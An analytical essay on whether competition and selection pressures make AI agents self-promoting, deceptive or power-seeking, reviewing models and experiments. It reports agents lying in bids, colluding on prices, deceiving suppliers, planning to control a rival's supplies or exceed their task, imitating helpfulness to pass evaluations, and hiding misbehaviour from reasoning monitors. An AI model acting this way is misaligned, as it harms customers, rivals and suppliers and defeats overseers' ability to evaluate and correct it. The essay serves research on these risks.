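Suppose that, with triangular noise, buyers destroyed machines with signals above 1.08 instead of 1.1. They would destroy 2% of ordinary machines' copies and 4.5% of the machines that make 1% too many copies. The ratio of these machines to ordinary ones would then shrink by about 1.6% a generation. Destroying just over 0.5% of ordinary copies would be enough to stop over-copying of every size.

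In a competitive market, no single firm has a reason to be this strict. As long as over-copying machines are rare, nearly every machine with a signal of 1.09 is ordinary, so a firm that destroys one almost always wastes a good machine. The firm bears the whole loss, while everyone benefits from the slower spread. A regulator could require all firms to use the stricter limit. A monopolist that owned every machine would also have a reason to use it, since over-copying would leave it with fewer goods to sell. Ely and Szentes don't compare monopoly with competition, so their theorem is evidence that intense competition may fail to stop self-promoting AI, but not that competition causes it.

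Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is unstable and that the one without consumption is stable, but they also don't show how, or how fast, an economy would move from one to the other. The growth factors apply while over-copying machines are too rare to affect prices. As these machines become common, a signal of 1.09 becomes better evidence of over-copying, and buyers should start to pay less. People would also notice goods disappearing from the shops, but in the model the price of a machine depends only on the signal about copies.

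Marginal Revolution suggested dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That would limit the total number of machines, but it wouldn't obviously help ordinary ones, because rising costs slow both types equally if buyers can't tell them apart. It also proposed a model in which machines reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of humans. This could make a bigger difference, because the owners of the losing machines would have a reason to expose the machines responsible.

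### Checking more than total output

Real buyers could learn a lot about an AI system without understanding its software. Ely and Szentes's over-copying machines can begin with an error in uploading the code, which a computer can detect by comparing the copy with the original. Buyers could reject any copy that differed, without knowing what the difference would do. This check takes little computation and is almost perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help with new versions, because developers change those on purpose and self-promotion could appear as a side effect of training.

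Buyers could also average records from many copies of the same system. With triangular noise and *a* = 0.1, the typical error in one record is about 4%, enough to hide a 1% deviation. Averaging 400 independent records reduces the typical error to about 0.2%, so the same deviation would stand out. Detecting a 0.1% deviation as clearly would take 40,000 records, which is feasible for a popular model.

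To pool records, buyers have to know which agents run the same software. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents currently lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite Pei (2025), who finds in theoretical work that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can survive among medium-lived ones.

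Regulators could require tests before an agent enters the market, or special training for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Hadfield and Koh compare this to licensing professionals. They think regulators will also need information that developers now keep secret. A regulator can test a finished car without knowing how the factory works, but evaluating a large AI model requires access to its training data and methods. Companies may still manipulate what they disclose, as banks have tended to game official stress tests.

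Switching costs make the problem worse than in the model, where firms can easily stop using a machine. If the booking agent wastes $10,000 a year on extra copies and moving to another vendor would cost $50,000, then even a university that discovers the waste would save money by switching only if it expects to keep the new agent for more than five years. Rival vendors could pay some of the cost of moving, and might offer more when they compete harder for new customers.

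### Rewards when evaluation is imperfect

Marginal Revolution also objected that destroying the machines they catch is the only response available to people in Ely and Szentes's model, and suggested a wider range of contracts between humans and machines. Lo and Zhao (2026) consider a broader set of human responses in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an AI system can use some of its resources to help people or use them all to replicate itself. Technical failures occasionally hit all the systems of one type at once. People then decide which systems to restore, and they may also reward helpful systems between failures.

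Suppose helping uses 10% of a system's resources, a failure occurs in one development cycle out of 50, and systems can't restore themselves. If people offer only restoration, selection favours any helping only when they restore at least 86% of the helpful systems and at most 14% of the others. At 90% accuracy, it favours systems that help about 8% of the time, and this rises to only 20% even at perfect accuracy.

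Rewards can achieve much more. At 90% accuracy, a reward that increases a helpful system's normal replication by 12.5% makes up for the replication it loses by helping, because a helpful system gets the reward nine times out of ten and an unhelpful one only once. Selection then favours systems that always help, even though people still sometimes misjudge which systems are helpful.

Imperfect evaluation does less damage here because people evaluate each action separately. A type of system that stops helping in 1% of its actions loses a corresponding share of its rewards, so even small deviations are penalised. In Ely and Szentes's model, people see only a noisy total, which hides small deviations much better than large ones. The university could therefore ask for an itemised bill, where a charge for an unnecessary copy may look suspicious even though it is too small to change the total noticeably.

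But someone has to evaluate the AI. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, selection among humans favours people who leave the evaluation to others. The evaluators then disappear, and selection for helpful AI ends. Evaluation can sustain itself if evaluators get enough extra benefit, but only once enough people are doing it. A market might provide that benefit if a careful buyer got a better agent than its competitors, but might not if the buyer's findings immediately became public.

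### How long the spread would take

Ely and Szentes's theorem doesn't give the number of generations the takeover would take. With triangular noise and *a* = 0.1, the fastest-growing type makes about 1% too many copies and gains about 0.5% a generation, so it would take roughly 930 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. If signals were ten times as precise, the theorem would still apply, but the fastest-growing type would make only about 0.01% too many copies and would take some 92,000 generations, about a hundred times as long.

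A generation could be the time from training one model to replacing it with the next. Lo and Zhao put this at three months to a year, so 930 generations would take about 230 to 930 years. That would leave plenty of time to improve inspection. If an automated process copied and reselected agents every day, 930 generations would take about two and a half years. Better signals would then matter much more, since 92,000 daily generations would still take about 250 years.

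Lo and Zhao's simulations also produce slow change. Each starts with AI systems that human control has made mostly helpful, then removes that control. In the three cases they study, the population typically takes 600 to 2,200 development cycles to come close to the behaviour that selection favours in the long run, or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 cycles per generation. People who checked the systems a few decades after the controls ended could therefore mistake a temporary state for a stable one.

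None of these delays applies to a habit that a developer installs in every user's agent with a single update.

### Judging AI by its outward behaviour

Boudry concedes to Müller and colleagues that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that this is "not without risk". He replies that breeders always did the same, and only recently gained tools such as gene editing that work on genes directly.

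Boudry's comparison is stronger than it first appears, because breeders select more strictly than the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model. A breeder who wants gentle dogs keeps only the gentlest puppies, whereas those buyers keep every machine within the normal range. Suppose the noise is triangular and buyers keep only machines whose signals are below the median for ordinary machines. The ratio of machines that make 1% too many copies to ordinary machines would then shrink by about 18% a generation, instead of growing by 0.5%. Discarding that much hardware would be ruinously expensive, but discarding half of the trial versions of a program may cost little.

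This works only if the errors are independent of the system people are judging. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines can't influence their own signals, but an AI system that feigned docility would be influencing its own. Choosing the systems that look best could then favour those that are best at looking good, and stricter selection would increase their advantage.

Lo and Zhao calculate which AI systems do best under different penalties for unhelpfulness. In their example, helpful behaviour slows a system's replication by 10%, convincingly imitating it slows replication by 15%, and escaping human control slows it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, and they penalise any system they consider unhelpful by reducing its replication. If the penalty is below about 12%, openly unhelpful systems do best. Between 12% and 56%, helpful systems do best. Above 56%, imitators do best, because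 they always pass the evaluation while evaluators wrongly fail some helpful systems.

More accurate evaluation of the helpful systems would widen this range. If evaluators made mistakes in fewer than about 5.6% of cases, helpful systems would beat the imitators even under the maximum penalty. But if imitation were easier than real help, no penalty would give helpful systems the advantage. The dispute between Boudry and Müller's group therefore depends largely on whether behaving well is easier for an AI system than passing the tests without doing so. Dog breeding provides little evidence about this, because dogs can't study how breeders evaluate them.

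Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that supports Müller's side. When developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This is direct evidence that selection can change an outward sign without changing the conduct behind it. But the developers penalised only one sign, and a buyer or auditor who uses several independent checks would be harder to fool.

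An auditing experiment could test the disagreement more directly. A developer could train a hidden habit of self-promotion into some copies of an agent, varying its strength, and ask auditors to find them. If the habit gave an advantage of 1% a generation, catching just over 1% of the copies that have it each generation would be enough to stop it spreading. For an advantage of 0.1%, just over 0.1% would be enough. If auditors achieved this even for the weakest habits, Boudry's confidence in selection by behaviour would look justified. If their detection rate fell much faster than the advantage did, small deviations could spread as Ely and Szentes predict.

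The developer would then have to copy the agents that passed and repeat the experiment over several rounds. If the auditors' success rate fell from round to round, selection would be favouring concealment, as Müller's group fears. A stable or rising rate would support Boudry.

Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal workings, could make the comparison with dog breeding obsolete. If it let auditors reliably find habits that behavioural tests miss, people would no longer have to rely on outward behaviour. The decisive test would come once developers trained models to pass the internal inspection. Inspection would give people a form of control that breeders never had if this training removed the habits along with the warning signs. If it removed only the warning signs, the internal readings would have the same weakness as the written reasoning that Baker and colleagues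 studied.

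## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

Researchers can test what a market selects for by copying its successful agents, removing the others and repeating the process for many rounds. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did this with groups of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. Most other experiments on competing agents don't include this copying step, so they don't show which agents would survive in a market. In some, researchers train a model on whatever its audience preferred, and in others an agent thinks about its rivals and changes its own plans.

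### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues ran every agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied only the system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents answered one question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. A wrong answer cost 500 in one market and nothing in the other, where agents instead paid 1 for every token they wrote (a token is a short word or part of a longer one).

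An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent then took its place, with a prompt copied from one of the five most profitable survivors and altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to vary the text. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten neutral trials without payments, replacing two randomly chosen agents each round with altered copies of other random agents.

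| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent must be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, each token costs 1, and an agent breaks even only if it writes no more than 100 per answer. Agents in the accuracy market ended up averaging 443 tokens per answer. At that length, an agent in the token market would lose 343 a round and go bankrupt in the third round, however good its answers were.

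The agents could not have planned any of this, because Pilgrim and colleagues didn't tell them how the market paid them, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the market. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" became common in the token market because agents that had them stayed solvent. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

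#### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so removing agents with long answers also removed most of the accurate ones. Among the 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, meaning that they change together because they share a cause. In the standard equation, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in 1983 to measure this kind of selection, the change in an unrewarded trait equals its heritable covariance with the rewarded trait times the strength of selection on the rewarded trait.

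Power-seeking could spread in the same way. Suppose booking agents that finish more jobs also tend to ask for more permissions. A university that renews agents for finishing jobs will end up with agents that hold more permissions, even if it never wanted that. The correlation can also help the buyer. If agents that follow instructions closely finish more jobs, the same renewals will favor obedient agents. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were connected, so their result shows that selection can change a trait it doesn't target, but not which traits accompany power-seeking.

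#### What the neutral trials add

Accuracy also rose in the neutral trials, from 38% to 67%, although nothing there favoured accurate agents. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or the rewriting model may tend to make prompts longer and more careful. If so, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market could come from rewriting, which the Price equation counts as transmission rather than selection.

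Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market with the neutral trials as well as with its own first round. They could attribute the higher accuracy in the accuracy market to selection, but not the longer answers there. They could also attribute the lower accuracy and shorter answers in the token market to selection. The token market is the more convincing case because selection there overcame any tendency of the rewriting to make agents more careful.

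An older experiment lacked such a comparison. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving resources to one another for ten generations. The top half survived each generation and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues recount that, with the same survival rule, cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5, and shrank with GPT-4o. Without neutral trials, it's hard to tell how much of this came from selection and how much from the way each model writes new strategies.

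#### Who set the terms of survival

The token market supports Hendrycks's prediction that selection can produce harmful agents without anyone intending it. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the selection criteria determined the result. By their test, the agents were domesticated, since the researchers controlled which prompts were copied. The market still produced agents that were nearly useless for arithmetic, because it paid for any answer.

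A buyer who checked the answers could have reversed this. If the token market had also fined agents 500 for each mistake, an agent with that market's final averages would have lost 510 a round, and one with the accuracy market's final averages would have lost 373. Both would still have gone bankrupt, but the second, more careful agent would have lasted longer. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment with such mixed incentives.

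Their agents also could not trade with, talk to or harm one another, which prevented collusion but left few ways to gain power. The experiment used one model and one kind of question, and the researchers used a pilot study to help choose settings such as the population size and the wording of the rewriting instruction. The experiment is strong evidence that a simple market can change a population of agents within 25 rounds, but weak evidence about how quickly this would happen in markets where customers complain.

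*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists selection pressures as a separate risk factor. Testing a model before release may miss these pressures because they can act without changing the model. In the arithmetic market, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the same in the last round as in the first, and only the mix of prompts had changed.

### Training on what audiences prefer

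Developers can also train the model itself to win customers. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for electoral candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 subjects for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each subject, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments.

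They tested each trained model against its untrained original and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points, and the last two columns show the share of messages with the harmful content.

| Task and harmful content | Model | Gain in win rate | Before training | After training |
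|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in most cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. That's a large increase, but GPT-4o still found no disinformation in more than 95% of the posts.

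The link between lying and winning is less clear. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Assuming the model wrote one pitch per product, misleading pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to thirteen. Llama's posts won more readers while containing less disinformation. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain became only 5.7% more deceptive.

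El and Zou also found a strong positive correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten comparisons. But each comparison includes only three versions of a model, the untrained original and two trained ones. A training method that increased both success and harmful content for unrelated reasons would produce a similar pattern.

The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles behind them, so it could not catch most falsehoods. A shopper who had to return a mislabelled camera would have given different feedback. But the gain in persuasiveness did carry over to humans in the one case El and Zou checked. People comparing Llama's pitches chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%.

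Training produced these changes, and would have done so without a rival company. The two versions that competed for approval came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its model on customers' preferences would run the same risk. Rivalry between companies might lead them to do more of this training, or it might give them a reason to protect their reputations. El and Zou's experiment did not test either possibility.

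### Agents that revise their own strategy

An agent can also respond to competition by rewriting its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for contracts in fifty business scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between two bids without seeing the profiles. A second GPT-4o agent, the auditor, sees everything and counts the false claims. After a session, the bidder reflects on what happened and revises its instructions once.

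In the version where nobody mentioned deception, the six models tested won an average of about 6% of contracts before this revision and 37% afterwards. They already made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions before the revision, compared with 94% afterwards, and the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.3 to 3.7. False claims increased much less than win rates, so much of the improvement may have come from better bids or more convincing lies rather than more frequent lying.

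Other results in the paper also complicate its subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. In one set of longer negotiations, between Kimi and Qwen, the reported win rate was 80% when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. When the researchers asked agents to become more honest, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session from it. Ying and colleagues interpret this number as rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The agents asked to be more honest may therefore not have been honest enough for a fair comparison.

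There is better evidence that deceptive strategies work in more settings than honest ones. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Gemini's and Qwen's deceptive strategies won all nine, while Qwen's honest strategy won two-thirds. An agent can exaggerate its abilities in any industry, but an honest bid depends on what the agent can offer. But nine scenarios are few, and the client never found out afterwards that the winner couldn't do the job.

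The agents generally knew they were being deceptive. In its private reflections, Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns when the researchers gave it no guidance about honesty. Agents that the researchers hadn't steered towards deception also recognised their deception in every session where the auditor found it. The result therefore comes from the agents' own reasoning. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. The experiment can't establish this because each agent made only one revision. To test it, the researchers would have to introduce a few honest agents into a deceptive population and copy the winners over many rounds.

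#### Agreeing not to compete

Agents may also respond to rivals by competing less. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) placed two GPT-5.2 agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its profit. They could see each other's prices but could not communicate. After each set of 30-period games in four markets, another model used the records to improve the agents' instructions. It did this three times and was not allowed to use the instructions to pass secret information.

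Prices were already above the competitive level before the first revision. The revisions didn't significantly change total profit, but they brought each agent's profit closer to what it would have earned under monopoly pricing. This change was statistically significant by the third revision (*p* = 0.03), though the evidence is modest because Tian compared several rounds and two measures of profit. The instructions are more informative, since they included avoiding an exact match with a rival's price and "ratcheting" prices upwards when the rival's drifted up. The agents also kept prices high in four new markets.

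Tian's two sellers followed the same instructions, which a model wrote to raise their combined profit, so they were more like two shops advised by the same consultant than independent rivals. Agents from separate vendors, each learning only from its own results, might find it harder to coordinate, although people in the earlier experiments on output eventually did.

Communication makes collusion easier. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. With every model tested, agents used the message channel to negotiate and enforce minimum prices. The experiment did not include larger auctions, so it is unclear whether more traders would have prevented this.

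A cartel gives its members power over buyers, so price-fixing is closer to power-seeking than a misleading sales pitch is. But Tian's agents could only set prices. They could not buy up supplies, gain control over a rival or prevent anyone from replacing them.

### Running a vending machine next to rivals

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives agents more freedom. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can write to one another.

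The business magazine Inc. Russia described Arena games from July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one game, Sol proposed that nobody should sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost them $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced Opus's water sales to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Opus proposed or joined a cartel in all six games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

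Some of Opus's conduct went beyond price-fixing. It started a wholesale business and offered its rivals discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them. The alternative was a price war. It also planned to install a second machine, although the task was to run one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Claude model, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate his prices. Fable 5 wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs calls this power-seeking.

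The second machine is a clear case of power-seeking because it exceeded the assigned task. Controlling a rival's supplies is harder to classify. The models' task was to make as much money as possible, which sets no limit on how much money or influence is enough. Nearly any gain in power can serve such a task, so an observer can't easily tell power-seeking from doing the job. The same plan would clearly go too far if a human owner only wanted a profitable vending machine.

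#### Differences between models

Models have competed in very different ways. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in this result, but if he was right, an agent could win without misconduct even against a rival that resorted to it.

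A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception or power-seeking of the kind found in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors. Misconduct returned with Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, so the results don't show a steady trend towards power-seeking. They are consistent with developers' training strongly influencing how an agent competes, though Andon Labs tested finished models and didn't identify what had changed.

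In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, both separately and against one another. Its report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found no collusion, but all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
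|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model ended with less money when it had rivals, and Sol won three of the four Arena games. This comes close to testing the effect of the number of competitors, since the same models ran the same kind of business with no rivals and then with two. But the balances measure success at the assigned task, not power-seeking. To test whether rivals make agents seek more power, researchers would have to count attempts to gain control over suppliers, competitors or additional machines in both settings. They would also need to adjust the setup somewhat, because an agent alone has no competitors to control.

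The number of games is also small. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, the averages of five solo runs have margins of error of roughly $1,000 to $2,000, so the $164 gap between Opus and Grok in the Arena is almost no evidence that one performs better than the other. The researchers regard the reports of misconduct as individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models.

In the July games, the models also knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that a person who lies in a board game may be honest at work, but says nobody has shown that today's models make the same distinction. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that same month gives his worry some support.

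Andon Labs doesn't copy the winning agents, so the Arena shows how models reason about rivals but not which models a market would select. Selection would begin if companies chose the models that finished with the most money. Opus 4.8 would then lose customers for earning less, whatever the reason, and its better conduct would disappear with it. But a company that had to deal with the same suppliers next year might prefer an agent that didn't cheat them.

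### A direct test of power-seeking under competition

Lost accuracy, deception and collusion are not the same as power-seeking. An agent can give wrong answers without gaining anything, or lie to win a contract and then do only the work it was hired for. Apart from Andon Labs' observations, the experiments described here didn't measure whether agents accumulated more resources or control than their task needed. None varied the number of rivals or the scarcity of resources while holding everything else constant and recording such accumulation.

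An experiment that did so could build on Pilgrim and colleagues' design. Twenty booking agents might each receive 1,000 computing credits and a list of jobs that needs at most 800. The simulated system would also offer things the jobs don't require, such as more credits from a shared pool, permission to change other agents' bookings, and a way to delay the nightly shutdown. Researchers would record what each agent had taken by the end of a round. Because the task has a clear limit, they could easily recognise when an agent had taken more than it needed.

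Half of the agents could start with prompts that encourage them to hoard reserves. If hoarding gave an advantage of 5% a round, these agents would make up about 77% of the population after 25 rounds. Chance can also change a small population a lot. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral trials, the most successful founder's descendants grew from 5% of the agents to an average of 32% without any selection. The new experiment would therefore also need neutral trials, and more than one run of each condition.

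Researchers could then divide the same twenty agents among one, two or ten vendors. They would have to replace the same number of agents each round in every condition, so that the effects of faster replacement weren't mistaken for effects of having more vendors. In other runs, they could shrink the shared pool to cover only 80% of the jobs, or give buyers itemised bills.

How the agents are divided among vendors could matter because hoarding hurts other agents. Suppose a hoarding agent completes one extra job but causes the other nineteen to miss three jobs between them. A single vendor that owns all twenty agents loses two jobs overall. A vendor with ten agents gains one and loses about 1.4, so it also has a reason to stop the hoarding. If ten vendors own two agents each, the hoarder's vendor gains one job and loses only about 0.16, while the other vendors bear the rest of the losses. More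 competition would make hoarding more common in this case, unless customers noticed it and left.

The experiment could also separate selection from reasoning. The agents would know that they had rivals in only half of the runs. If informed agents took more than they needed from the first round, their reasoning would be responsible. If uninformed agents took little at first and more in later rounds, and this increase didn't happen in the neutral trials, selection would be the better explanation.

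The buyers would be the hardest part to make realistic. A simulated university might overlook a padded bill that a real administrator would question, or question one that a real administrator would accept. El and Zou's comparison with human shoppers offers a partial solution. Researchers could show real administrators a sample of the bills and use their answers to set how often the simulated buyers drop an agent for taking too much.

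## What rivalry has done to the conduct of firms and AI developers

Competition can raise or lower the removal rate *d* by changing how carefully people decide which AI systems to release, buy and withdraw.

### How competition changes what firms can afford

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) treats ethical conduct as something that a firm's owner spends money on, and spends less on when profits fall. If one shoemaker hires children, its costs fall and it cuts its prices. Its rivals then earn less, and some of them hire children too, although they disapprove of it as much as before. The paper explains corruption, inflated executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercialisation of universities in similar ways, without assuming that anyone has become greedier.

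His account of corruption suggests that misconduct will spread when both parties to it gain. If an official demands a bribe for a permit that the firm is entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. But a bribe to overlook an import duty lowers the firm's costs, so neither side will report it, and honest importers have to compete with a cheaper rival. A booking agent that hoards computing time, leaving less for other universities, is more like the second case, since its vendor and its buyer both gain.

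Shleifer also described firms competing for investors. During the technology bubble, many young companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, so their survival could depend on a high share price. An AI developer that depends on new investment is under similar pressure, even if its customers would wait another month for a safer model.

He thought moral persuasion could work on Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand name, but not on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. He still expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct. Long-run improvement is somewhat reassuring when a society can correct its mistakes late, as it can with child labour laws, but much less so when a mistake might be catastrophic.

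Shleifer gave examples but did not measure the effect of competition. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment with a competitive condition and a control, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. On average, competition made moral behaviour worse by about 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour is normally distributed, a random competitor would behave worse than a random non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

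Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169. If these effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of such experiments. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher didn't show even suggestive evidence of harm. These results are good evidence against a large general effect on individuals. They provide little evidence about Shleifer's mechanism, because nobody in the experiments ran a firm that could go bankrupt.

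Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment closer to AI development. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The planned tests did not show the expected effects. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

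An exploratory analysis found that among players who were level and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised their own odds of an unsafe choice by roughly 80%. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, which is weaker evidence than the word "drives" in the paper's title implies. A setback in this game affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a real AI disaster might affect everyone.

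### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of that situation, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

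Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

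If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can be. Suppose the strongest team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If it chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it only with a safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the runner-up doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

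The table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived to three situations.

| *μ* | Enmity | Teams | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, teams know their own capability | Disaster risk, teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3% | 10% |
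| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Ignorance is safest in every case, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to take risks.

### When rivals might hold back

Teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what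 the firms expect of each other. When it is high, restraint can still be an equilibrium, but racing at all times cannot.

Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they developed together at full speed, that safety advances at half that speed, and that the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Both firms then gain more from keeping level with safety than from racing forever if the risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 10%, or 5% a year. They may race anyway, since each might expect the other to. But self-interest can produce restraint without any agreement, which the older model doesn't allow for.

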